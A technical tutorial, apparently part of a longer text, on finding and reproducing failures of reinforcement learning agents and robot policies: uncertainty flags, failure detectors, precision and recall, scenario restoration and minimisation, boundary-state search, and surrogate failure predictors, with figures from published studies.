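Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and every copy splits its probability evenly between them. The average is also even, both terms equal 1, and D is 0. If half the copies always go left and half always go right, the average is still even, but each copy has zero entropy and D is 1. A tester who had trained only one of these copies would have found no uncertainty. However, disagreement does not prove inexperience, because the copies may have learned different routes that work equally well. Models that predict the next observation avoid this problem, since the tester can compare their predictions with what actually happened.

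### The Frogger study

Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether people could infer an agent's strengths and weaknesses from flagged moments. They used three agents, including the one with the excessive penalty for drowning, which they named Fear-water. Optimized had the ordinary reward and a range of vision tuned to the game. High-vision also had the ordinary reward but could detect cars from much further away, which made it overcautious on the road. Each agent played 2,000 games after training.

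| Agent | Mean level reached | Lives lost in river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to move limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 3,460 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 4,326 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 6,000 |

The best agent drowned most often and the worst never drowned, so death counts alone do not show where an agent is weak. This is partly because agents that get further make more crossings and have more chances to drown. An agent has to bring two frogs across to finish a level, so the Optimized agent's mean level of 4.6 implies at least seven safe crossings per game, compared with between two and three for the High-vision agent. The Optimized agent drowned almost six times as often as the High-vision agent in total, but at most about 2.5 times as often per safe crossing.

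The researchers recruited 82 people online and excluded five who did badly on a quiz about the rules or rushed. Each participant watched six of eleven types of video summary, all of which showed the three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that viewers would take them for people. Of the eleven types, six showed four short clips of a single kind of moment: high or low points of value, certain or uncertain decisions, or frequent or infrequent situations. Three mixed opposite kinds, one contained a clip of every kind, and one followed the agent continuously from a low point of value to a high one. Viewers then rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. They also marked where on the screen it spent its time and where it needed practice.

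To check the ratings, the researchers compared the relative scores that viewers gave the three agents with the agents' relative performance. They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the greatest possible mismatch.

| Moments shown | Error on level | Error on need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Low points of value | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
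| Uncertain decisions | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence from low to high value | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Viewers who saw only low points of value misjudged the agents on both questions. Viewers who saw infrequent situations badly misjudged the levels but were nearly right about which agents needed help. Those who saw a mix of frequent and infrequent situations did well on both questions. The type of summary had no significant effect on viewers' confidence, so they could not easily tell when the clips were misleading them.

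No summary revealed what was wrong with the Fear-water agent. Viewers thought it needed equal practice in every part of the screen, but its difficulty was jumping onto logs at the river. Its behavior was so uniform that the signals had little variation to detect. The scoring was also flawed, because the researchers measured the need for practice in each region by the number of deaths there and left out lives lost to the move limit. This agent never died in the river, so a viewer who correctly named the river would have been marked wrong.

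### Failure detectors for robots

The Frogger study did not measure how often a flagged moment led to a lost life. Studies of robots have measured the link between warning signals and failure, but the robots' policies learned by imitating demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The benchmark by Mittag and colleagues used a reinforcement learning agent but did not measure whether the agent went on to fail.

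Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, each of which reduces the robot's observations or planned movements to a single number at every time step. They fitted the scores to successful demonstrations and then set most of the alarm thresholds from successful runs:

$$\text{alarm if} \quad D_t > \mu_t + h_t$$

Here D_t is the score at time t, μ_t is the average score of successful runs at that time, and h_t is a margin wide enough to keep about 95% of successful runs below the threshold throughout. Under the same conditions, no more than about 5% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. With the best-performing score in each setting, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A tester should expect somewhat lower accuracy because they have to choose a score before knowing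 which one works best.

The 5% limit did not hold when conditions changed. Detectors with thresholds set in familiar conditions sometimes flagged most of the successful runs when the towel was green or started out crumpled.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to reduce such false alarms by combining two signals. One is a novelty score from random network distillation, applied to the policy's internal representation of what the robot observes. The other is the entropy of a batch of planned movements sampled from the policy. The detector raises an alarm only when both stay high over a short window. The researchers grouped the runs of five tasks by outcome and by whether they had altered the scene. On average, both signals were higher for failures in ordinary scenes than for successes in altered ones. With the best settings,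 the combined detector caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. Raising an alarm when either signal alone was high caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the window and the type of threshold based on performance on the same five tasks.

*SAFE* (2025) tests detectors on robot policies that follow written instructions. It reports the chance that a detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, where guessing would again give 50%. The table gives results for two policies, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, on simulated tasks that were new to the detectors.

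| Signal | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy among the policy's output tokens | 53% | 63% |
| Entropy of ten sampled actions, sorted into groups | 51% | 81% |
| Random network distillation | 47% | 82% |
| Distance from stored runs (cosine) | 69% | 85% |
| SAFE, a small network trained on passed and failed runs | 73% | 80% |

How useful a signal is can depend on the policy. Random network distillation worked well on π₀-FAST but did slightly worse than guessing on OpenVLA. The distance and novelty scores also compared each run with recorded failures as well as successes, an advantage that a pure outlier measure lacks. Results can change sharply between tasks too. In another simulator, Mahalanobis distance scored 88% on tasks the detector had examples from and 53% on new ones.

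None of these comparisons includes the temporal-difference error, because imitation learning provides no reward to calculate it from. The nearest substitute is STAC, which measures how much the robot's planned movements have changed since its previous plan. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, STAC usually raised an alarm only after an average successful run would have ended. *ActProbe* (2026) also uses changes between successive plans, along with the size of the planned movements, and claims a 9.0% improvement over earlier methods in early detection on unseen tasks.

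Some failures occur without any sign of uncertainty in the policy. In two of the examples in *SAFE*, the robot misses the object and then makes the placing movement anyway. The value estimate may not help either. In *FAR*, a method for robots that retry after failing, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) note that standard value estimates tend to be too high in situations outside the training data. An agent can therefore approach a failure with one strongly preferred action and a high value estimate. A novelty score might still flag the situation, but if the situation is familiar, the tester has only the outcome to go by.

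### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how good a flag is. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that fail, and recall is the share of failures that the flag catches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

TP is the number of flagged failures, FP the number of flagged successes, and FN the number of unflagged failures. In the towel experiment, treating every green towel as a flag gives a precision of 24/50 (48%) and a recall of 24/33 (73%).

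Accuracy, the share of all episodes classified correctly, is misleading when failures are rare. On one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, placing a can in a bin, a policy succeeded in 98% of 1,000 runs. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate there and would catch nothing. (The paper also reports a weighted accuracy, which multiplies the share of failures caught by the proportion of successful runs. By that formula, a detector that raised an alarm on every run of this task would also score 98%.)

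Precision falls as failures become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. Suppose an agent fails in 100 of 10,000 episodes and the detector performs at the rates Römer and colleagues measured.

| Alarm rule and threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, most sensitive threshold | 91 | 3,465 | 2.6% |
| Both signals, band around successful runs | 72 | 1,584 | 4.3% |
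| Both signals, constant threshold | 59 | 1,287 | 4.4% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93 | 5,643 | 1.6% |
| Either signal, most sensitive threshold | 100 | 9,405 | 1.1% |

With the first rule, about 39 flagged episodes in 40 would be successes. If half of all episodes failed, its precision would be 72%. The measured rates come from tests with many altered scenes, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer false alarms. But even a detector that caught all 100 failures and flagged only 5% of successes would have a precision of 17%.

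A flag can be useful even when its precision is low. Episodes flagged by the first rule are 2.6 times as likely to fail as randomly chosen episodes, and those flagged by the second are 4.3 times as likely. A tester finds more failures per flag with the second rule but misses fewer failures with the first. If rerunning episodes in the simulator takes little time or compute, it makes sense to accept more false alarms and discard them later.

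### Deciding which flags to keep

Before building scenarios, the tester can work through the flagged situations in four steps.

1. **Rerun with several seeds.** Restore the saved simulator state and run perhaps 20 episodes. Changing only the policy's seed tests whether an unlucky draw from its action probabilities caused the failure. Changing only the environment's seed tests the effect of chance events. For an agent that normally fails 1% of the time, three or more failures in 20 reruns would occur by luck about once in a thousand cases, so a tester who checks 1,000 flags should expect one such result. Twenty clean reruns are weaker evidence than they look, since an agent that fails 14% of the time would produce them in one case out of 20.

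How often failures repeat depends on the task. When Hao and colleagues allowed a robot up to five attempts, its success rate rose only from 36.0% to 37.3% at poking a cube, but from 46.7% to 80.7% at opening a door. The robot retried in the scene left by the failed attempt. A tester should restore the original scene, because a displaced object can make the task easier or harder.

2. **Compare with a reference policy.** Run another agent, a hand-written controller or a human player from the same state. If the reference succeeds where the agent keeps failing, the situation is solvable and the agent is at fault. In Frogger, the Optimized agent could serve as the reference for the Fear-water agent, since both have the same vision. From the grass beside the river, one regularly gets frogs to the lilypads and the other never does, which reveals the difficulty that all eleven summaries missed. If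 the reference fails too, the situation may already be lost, and the tester should restart from an earlier step.

3. **Check the failure condition.** Watch some of the failures and some of the successes. Xu and colleagues found that successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were often slow or jerky, and they suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. A condition can also be too broad. The High-vision agent lost 3,027 lives to the move limit, which matters to a player but not to a tester who is interested only in collisions. After changing the condition, the tester has to relabel the whole record and recalculate precision and recall.

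4. **Keep or discard.** The decision depends on the reruns and the reference.

| Agent's reruns | Reference policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fails nearly every time | Succeeds | Keep |
| Fails more often than in ordinary episodes | Fails less often than the agent | Keep, and record both failure rates |
| Fails nearly every time | Also fails, even from earlier steps | Set aside until someone shows that it is solvable |
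| Never fails | Any result | Discard, or rerun more if a failure would be severe |

Failed episodes that were not flagged should go through the same steps, because for an agent like Fear-water they may be the only evidence of the problem.

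## Turning a flagged interaction into a scenario that can be run

The tester has to turn each flagged interaction they keep into a scenario that the simulator can run many times and in many versions. Suppose a warehouse cart crashed into a box. In the record, the cart was moving at 5 m/s with the box 4 m ahead, and the coefficient of friction between its wheels and the floor was 0.4. The tester wants to know which of these conditions led to the crash, and whether the cart also crashes under similar ones.

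### Restoring the situation

Loading the simulator state saved at the flagged step is the most exact method. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it on 629 failures of a robot policy that follows written instructions. They also had to reconstruct the state of the gripper's controller, which depends on earlier commands. The tester has to restore the agent's own memory too. An agent that observes the last four video frames needs all four, or its input may not show which way objects are moving.

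A simple check is to restore the same snapshot several times and compare the copies. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) does this with five copies and a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. All 144 snapshot checks in its main test passed, and the check caught the change in all 45 trials where one field was deliberately altered. The check can't detect anything the snapshot left out, because all five copies lack it. In a simulator without random events, the tester can look for such gaps by replaying the actions recorded after the snapshot and comparing the new observations with the recorded ones.

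If nobody saved the simulator state, the tester can replay the recorded actions from the start of the episode. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, replay reproduced 65 of 80 error states. A main cause of the mismatches was state left over from earlier tasks. For example, some screens list apps by most recent use, so the same actions can have a different result. The researchers rebuilt the other 15 states by hand and saved them as snapshots. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests coding agents on work that another agent has begun, replays the earlier commands once and saves a checkpoint that every test starts from.

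Without a snapshot or a working replay, the tester has to enter the recorded settings, which for the cart are speed, distance and friction. The scenario then lacks anything the record omits, such as a swaying load.

### Choosing how far back to start

If a scenario starts too late, the agent has no chance. If it starts too early, the agent may take a different path and never reach the difficult moment. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) locates the point of no return by restoring states along a failed episode and running the policy four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The estimated chance of recovery is

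$$\hat{R}_t = \frac{\text{successful runs from step } t}{4}$$

The point of no return is the earliest tested step from which this estimate stays at or below 0.1. With four runs per state, this means that every run from that step and from all later tested steps fails. The researchers tested 838 states from 51 failures. Four runs per state is a small sample, since a policy that recovers 30% of the time will fail all four in 24% of cases.

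The point of no return depends on the policy, and a better policy might still recover after it. The most useful starting states come after the agent's point of no return but before the point where a reference policy also fails, because the agent nearly always fails from them although success is still possible. *SimPT* (2026) automates part of this search. It runs a programmed expert from the latest saved snapshot of a failed episode, then tries earlier snapshots until the expert succeeds.

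People often cannot identify the exact frame in which a failure began, so Li and colleagues had an annotator mark an interval, usually 10 to 40 frames (half a second to two seconds). They collected human corrections starting from ten random frames in each interval and started tests from the midpoint.

### Finding out what matters and varying it

The tester changes one setting at a time and reruns the scenario to find out which settings matter. The results for the cart might look like this (the numbers are invented).

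| Change to the recorded scenario | Crashes in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Box of another colour | 17 |
| Dimmer lighting | 18 |
| Speed 4.5 m/s instead of 5 | 7 |
| Friction 0.5 instead of 0.4 | 9 |

Colour and lighting make no clear difference, so the tester can hold them fixed and vary speed and friction. Single changes do not reveal the effect of combinations, however. The distance a cart needs to stop is

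$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 5 m/s and a friction of 0.4, this is 3.2 m. Raising only the speed to 5.5 m/s gives 3.9 m, and lowering only the friction to 0.35 gives 3.6 m, so in both cases the cart can still stop before the box. With both changes it needs 4.4 m and can't.

A variant can also fail for a different reason from the original. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with failures of Autoware, a driving system. Language models received a description of how each failure came about and what had to stay the same, such as another vehicle blocking the car's route, and then proposed changes to the weather, the route or the other road users. Of 180 variants, 94 produced some failure, but reviewers judged that only 65 clearly kept the original mechanism.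 Another 34 kept part of it or were uncertain. Collisions were especially hard to preserve, with 8 clear successes among 72 variants.

The description may not have helped much. When the models received only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure, 53 of 180 variants clearly kept the mechanism, compared with 65 when the models had the description. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). In one case, a model given the simpler prompt changed a collision into a red-light violation. A variant like that can still be useful, but the tester should record it as a separate failure.

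### Removing what the failure does not need

A recorded failure usually includes objects and events that did not contribute to it. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* calls a failing scenario minimal if no smaller part of it also fails. Its algorithm, delta debugging, splits the scenario into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the scenario with each part removed. Whenever a smaller version fails, the algorithm continues with that version, and if none fails, it splits the scenario more finely. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear. The result may not be minimal, because removing two elements together might still leave a failing scenario. In driving tests, the elements can be other road users or stretches of time, and *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes methods for both.

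The original delta debugging algorithm assumes that a scenario either always fails or never does. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts it to simulations whose results vary between runs. In its example, a rover has left its track by the 17th of 20 recorded positions. The method drops the later positions and restarts the rover at the 9th. If the rover still leaves the track, the method tries starting at the 13th and then the 15th. When the rover stays on the track from the 15th, the method goes back to the 14th, and the shortened scenario starts there.

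By default, the basic version runs every candidate 30 times. It then uses one statistical test to compare how often the candidate and the original fail, and a second to compare the failures themselves. The failures count as similar if the second test gives a p-value above 0.05, although a real difference can also give such a value when there are few runs. A faster version runs each candidate once and repeats it mainly when that run does not reproduce the failure. Valle and colleagues tested the method on a rover and an elevator system and found that the shortened scenarios often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added random variation.

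### Recording the pass condition

Every scenario needs a rule for passing and a time limit. The cart might pass if it stops within five seconds without touching the box. If the cart starts at rest, the rule should also require it to reach its destination, because otherwise it could pass by not moving.

The tester also has to check that the simulator applies the rule correctly. *ICSFuzz* (2024) looks for collisions that a driving simulator's own detector misses. Cao and colleagues reviewed 169 runs that had triggered a failure label. The reviewers disagreed with the label in 13 runs, and another 19 were uncertain. Simulator crashes need a separate label. *SWE-Residual* does not count a score of zero as a failure if the infrastructure or the scoring program broke down.

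### Boundary states and the Super Mario study

A tester can also find difficult starting points by searching the environment. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) did this for Super Mario Bros. They call a state unsafe if it breaks the safety rule, which here means Mario loses a life. A state is bad if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it, as when Mario is already falling into a pit. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state.

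The search tries an action, continues from the resulting state and backs up whenever Mario dies. If every action from a state leads to a dead end, it backs up further. It stops when it reaches the goal. Suppose it goes from the start, s₀, to s₁ and tries an action that leads to s₂, from which every path ends in death. It returns to s₁ and takes another action, which eventually leads to the goal. Then s₁ is a boundary state, and the successful path becomes the reference path.

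If actions have random outcomes, the search has to try each action several times. By the same calculation as for random testing, it needs 22 tries to have a 90% chance of observing an outcome that has a probability of 10%.

The basic test replays the actions up to a boundary state, then lets the agent play the next 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies during them. Tappler and colleagues ran each test ten times. They also started tests a few steps before or after each boundary state on the reference path. In a third set, they went back k steps and forced every possible sequence of k actions before letting the agent play. With five actions and k = 2, this gives 25 tests per boundary state.

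The three tested agents were each trained for 80,000 episodes. The agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed about 10% of the basic tests. The agent with the most actions failed about 38%, and it had the fewest problems at the early boundary states, which it had met most often in training. Starting tests slightly before or after the boundary states revealed failures that the basic tests had missed. On the game's second level, even the safest agent failed nearly every time at several boundary states.

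Across agents and stages of training, a higher reward usually went with fewer failures (a correlation of −0.7). But among agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest had the lowest reward.

Running each test ten times can still miss a weakness. In an additional experiment, the agent failed at one boundary state during the basic tests but did not fail there during a larger set that included the same test.

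With this method, every start on the reference path has a known solution, because the search went on from there to the goal. The tests with forced actions lack this guarantee, so they may put Mario in a position where death is unavoidable and still count it as the agent's failure. The percentages don't show how often the agents would fail in ordinary play, because an agent might rarely reach these states by itself.

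### Generating scenarios without a recorded case

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate new images instead of restoring old ones. They train a network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress each frame into a short list of numbers and rebuild the frame from it. They then adjust these numbers until the rebuilt image produces a chosen response in the agent. To find situations where the agent expects little reward whatever it does, they minimise

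$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

where qᵢ is the agent's value estimate for action i, and β sets how closely the result follows the highest estimate. For estimates of 2, 5 and 8 with β = 1, the result is 7.84. Minimising it therefore mainly lowers the value of the best action. An additional penalty keeps the numbers within the range the network learned, so that the images still look like the game.

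For each action in Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers searched for images in which the agent gave that action a high value. The results for every action included images with very little oxygen left, when the only sensible action is to surface. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and test games confirmed that most of its deaths were from suffocation.

They also trained a driving agent among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. The low-value images contained traffic lights and other cars, but none showed a pedestrian about to be hit. The researchers suspected that the agent did not treat pedestrians as a danger, so they built a test environment in which people crossed while looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over. The search had not produced this scenario because it relied on the agent's value estimate, which was not low in front of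 a pedestrian, so the researchers had to notice what was missing.

A generated image is also not a scenario, because it lacks the full simulator state. The images were new, differing from the closest training frame in 25% of their pixels on average, but some may show impossible situations. The rebuilt frames can lose important details too. When an agent played Q*bert from rebuilt frames instead of real ones, its average score fell from 64 to 31, though in Pong it stayed at 14.

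Later methods change the simulator's settings directly, so their results can run immediately. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a second agent to edit recorded traffic. This agent can change a vehicle's path, add a vehicle or block part of the road. Its final reward is higher when fewer of the tested car's predefined driving plans are safe, but it receives a penalty if none are. After each edit, it also receives a penalty if a model trained on real traffic rates the change as unlikely.

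The tested cars crashed in 7.8% of the edited scenarios and in 4.3% of those generated by STRIVE, an earlier method. The edited scenarios also had a lower rate of traffic-rule violations, 1.6% against 2.1%. The paper claims greater plausibility on every measure, but in its results STRIVE's accelerations matched real traffic slightly more closely.

In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) search for starting positions that lead to varied behaviour. They measure an agent's certainty in an episode as the average probability of the actions it took, and they describe low certainty as a sign of possible weakness. But their score rewards episodes whose certainty differs from that of earlier episodes, so an unusually confident episode can also score well. For continuous control tasks, they found the method most informative about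 policies early in training, but testers usually work with fully trained policies.

Liu and colleagues include plausibility and solvability in the editor's reward, where a high risk score can outweigh them. Cao and colleagues changed how these checks work in *Bug2Scenario*. The language model proposes a change only in general terms. Fixed rules then turn the proposal into simulator settings and reject impossible placements before the run, and reviewers judge the result afterwards. Other recent work has returned to recorded cases. *RoboRecover* (2026), for example, is a set of 2,000 scenarios, at least half of which come from robots' own errors.

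### Could it happen, and could any policy pass it?

A varied or generated situation might be impossible, unlike a correctly restored one, which has already happened at least in the simulator. The tester can check that each setting lies within its possible range, that the settings fit together (no icy floor in a heated hall) and that some sequence of actions leads to the situation from an ordinary start. Limiting the size of each change is not enough, because small changes can add up. In *GENESIS-RL* (Yang, Beck and colleagues, 2024), a learned agent could change each weather setting by at most 5% of its range per step, but 20 steps could still turn a clear day into the thickest fog.

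Learned plausibility scores can penalise the rare events the tester is looking for. A model trained only on careful pedestrians would probably have given a low score to the distracted ones who exposed the driving agent's weakness. The tester should therefore discard physically impossible scenarios, but review unlikely ones before rejecting them.

A single success by the reference policy that helped check the flags is also enough to show that a new variant is solvable. In *FailPoint-X*, a human operator who took over around the time of the robot's error succeeded in 88.8% of attempts. Failed attempts do not prove that success is impossible. For one task, collection stopped after two attempts from the same start ran out of time, so a longer or more skilful attempt might have worked. Proving that no policy can pass requires an exhaustive search or a physical limit.

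The cart has such a limit. Ignoring reaction time, the highest speed from which it can stop within 4 m is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2\mu g d} = \sqrt{2 \times 0.4 \times 9.81 \times 4} \approx 5.6 \text{ m/s}$$

If the tester varies the recorded speed of 5 m/s uniformly by up to 1 m/s either way, about 20% of the scenarios will have speeds above 5.6 m/s. No policy can pass these by braking, so even a perfect driver would appear to fail them. With a delay of 0.1 seconds before the brakes act, the limit falls to 5.2 m/s and the share of impossible scenarios rises to 39%.

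The tester can leave these speeds out or start the cart further back. From 6 m/s the cart needs 4.6 m to stop, so a start 6 m from the box would be fair. If the cart can steer around the box, some of the excluded scenarios may be solvable. The tester can also keep the impossible scenarios but change the pass condition. With full braking and no delay, a cart that starts at 6 m/s hits the box at about 2.1 m/s, so a much faster impact would show that the agent braked too late or too gently.

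## Predicting which untried scenarios will fail

Varying recorded interactions only produces scenarios similar to those the agent has already encountered. To search more widely, a tester can sample thousands of new scenarios at random and use a failure predictor, which some papers call a surrogate, to choose which few to run.

The predictor has to learn from examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues' median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, collecting 200 falls would take about 22 million episodes, more than 70 times as many as the agent was trained on.

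### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues got their examples from the agent's own training. Early versions of an agent fail often, and the training log can hold the starting scenario and outcome of every episode. From this log they trained a network to estimate

$$f(x,\theta) \approx P(\text{failure} \mid x, \theta)$$

where x is the scenario and θ describes the version of the agent that ran it. For both tasks θ included the training stage, as a fraction of the total. For the humanoid it also included the amount of random noise that the training procedure added to the agent's actions. To score scenarios for the finished agent, a tester sets the stage to the end of training and the noise to zero. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

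They explain why this can work with a simplified case. Suppose that the true failure probability is a product of two factors,

$$f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where g(x) is the difficulty of the scenario and h(θ) is the agent's general tendency to fail. If the network needs a fixed number of failures to learn g, an agent that fails r times as often lets it learn g from r times fewer episodes. An early version that falls once in 1,000 episodes would produce 200 falls in 200,000 episodes instead of 22 million. The network will still estimate h badly for the finished agent, because it has few failures to go by. But if its estimate of h is ten times too high, the predicted risk of every scenario is ten times too high, and their order stays the same. A search needs only the order.

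Real failures do not factorise so neatly, since an agent may learn to handle one kind of difficult start long before another. The network receives the scenario and the training stage together, so it can represent these differences if it has enough data. But it can't learn about a kind of failure that no earlier version of the agent showed, so the method assumes that early and late agents fail in related ways.

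For the humanoid, the predictor compares a new pose with the 32 most similar ones in the log:

$$f = \frac{b + \sum_{i \in \text{failures}} w_i}{2b + \sum_i w_i}$$

Here wᵢ is larger for more similar poses, and b is a small constant that the network learns. If b = 0.1 and the weights sum to 5, with 0.5 of that from failures, the predicted risk is 0.6/5.2, or about 12%. If the new pose resembles nothing in the log, all the weights are close to zero and the predicted risk is about 50%. Unfamiliar poses therefore rank near the top, much as they would with an outlier detector.

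### Searching with the predictor

If the tester knew the true failure probabilities, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the riskiest scenario again and again. With estimates, this could waste the whole budget on one scenario that the predictor has misjudged. Uesato and colleagues used a more cautious procedure:

1. Draw n scenarios at random, in the proportions in which they normally occur.
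2. Compute the predicted risk of each and run the agent on the riskiest one.
3. If the agent passes, draw n new scenarios and repeat.

They set n to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. In the driving task, a scenario is the shape of a race track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. The table gives the expected number of episodes to the first failure for the median of five agents, with the range in brackets.

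| Search | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replay of training failures | Found none | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

The time savings are smaller because training the predictor takes 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With training included, the search took about 6 minutes instead of 2.7 hours for driving, and 76 minutes instead of 77 hours for the humanoid.

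Over 33 rounds, the humanoid search scores 330,000 poses, runs only 33 of them, and finds one fall. At a rate of one fall in 110,000, running all of them would produce about three. The gain therefore depends on drawing and scoring scenarios with almost no compute. With ten times as many scenarios per round, the median dropped to 3 episodes in driving and 11 for the humanoid. With a tenth as many, it rose to 23 and 173.

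Replay found no failures in the driving task because the agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the tracks in their training log could occur in the test, and the agents passed all of them. The search therefore fell back on random testing, as it did for one of the humanoid agents.

Later versions of an agent are not always more reliable. Across the 50 saved versions of a humanoid agent, the failure rate went up and down during training, and the last version was not among the safest. For the humanoid search, the researchers therefore tested the version of each agent that their method rated most reliable, which made failures harder to find.

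### Changing scenarios to raise the predicted risk

Random sampling can find only the failures that happen to be in the sample. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents INDAGO, a tool that changes a scenario step by step to raise its predicted risk of failure. In one of the paper's three tasks, the agent has to park a car in a marked space, and the scenario specifies the target space, the other occupied spaces, and the car's starting position and heading. In the other two, a humanoid has to walk from a slightly altered starting posture and a car has to stay on a generated track.

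INDAGO's predictor is a small classifier that receives the scenario but not the training stage. To keep out failures that say little about the finished agent, the researchers dropped the earliest episodes, which for parking meant half the log. INDAGO then calculates how much the predicted risk would change with each setting,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

and changes the one with the most influence. Suppose that the agent once failed with a car parked beside the target but has since learned to cope. If the heading has the largest effect on the predicted risk, INDAGO turns the car at the start, perhaps until it faces away from the space, and the agent may fail again.

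The tool offers two kinds of search. Hill climbing makes several altered copies of one scenario, keeps the riskiest and repeats. A genetic algorithm works with a population of scenarios, swapping settings between pairs before altering them. Both can start from failures in the training log. The table gives the average number of failures among 100 proposed scenarios.

| Search | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
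|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riskiest of a large random sample | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The classifier used for these results was weak. On episodes held out from its training, it had 24% precision and 17% recall for parking, 62% and 48% for the humanoid, and 25% and 12% for driving. Biagiola and Tonella prioritized precision over recall when choosing it because a false alarm wastes a simulator run. They argue that a predictor can guide a search usefully even if it is inaccurate.

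Replaying the training failures produced 31 failures in parking, more than either search, and 13 in driving, more than one search but fewer than the other. Since a replay takes only one run per recorded failure, it makes sense to try it first. But its success depended on the agent. With agents trained in easier environments, replay found only 1 failure in parking, 1 in humanoid and 2 in driving.

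Those easier environments also left few failures to learn from, only 17 in parking and 13 in driving. The researchers therefore trained a second predictor to estimate how close the agent comes to failing, which it can learn even from episodes that the agent passes. It predicts how long the agent takes to park, how close the humanoid comes to falling, or how far the car strays from the middle of the track. Hill climbing from random scenarios with this predictor found 3 failures in parking, 12 with the humanoid and 10 in driving.

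All the failures in the main experiment were avoidable. Biagiola and Tonella continued training each agent on the scenarios it had failed, and it learned to pass them.

### Counting different failures

Are 27 failures in parking 27 different problems, or one problem found 27 times? To measure this, Biagiola and Tonella sorted the failures from all the searches into clusters. They did this once by the settings of the scenario and once by the path that the agent took. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a search found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread:

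$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \log_2 \eta_i$$

where k is the number of clusters and ηᵢ is the share of the search's failures in cluster i. Suppose there are four clusters and two searches find 20 failures each. If one search finds five in every cluster, its coverage is 100% and its entropy is 1. If the other finds 17 in one cluster and one in each of the rest, its coverage is also 100%, but its entropy is 0.42.

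In parking, the genetic algorithm found twice as many failures as hill climbing, but nearly all of them started from similar situations. The entropy of its scenarios was 2%, compared with 93% for hill climbing. Biagiola and Tonella therefore recommend hill climbing unless the number of failures matters more than their variety.

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) present INDAGO-Nexus, a tool that searches for scenarios that have a high predicted risk and differ from those it has already selected. These two aims can conflict. Suppose three candidates have predicted risks of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, and their distances from earlier selections are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. No candidate is better than another on both measures. The tool can pick either the first, which has the highest risk, or the second, which is the best compromise because it is close to the highest on both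 measures.

In parking, INDAGO-Nexus worked better with the compromise, finding 10 failures in 7 clusters in the median run, compared with 7 failures in 4 clusters when it picked the highest risk. INDAGO's genetic algorithm found more failures, 14.5, but in only 5 clusters. In driving, INDAGO-Nexus covered 5.5 clusters with the compromise and 6 with the highest risk, while INDAGO covered 3. The INDAGO-Nexus driving results varied widely between runs, however. For the humanoid, both tools found one kind of failure.

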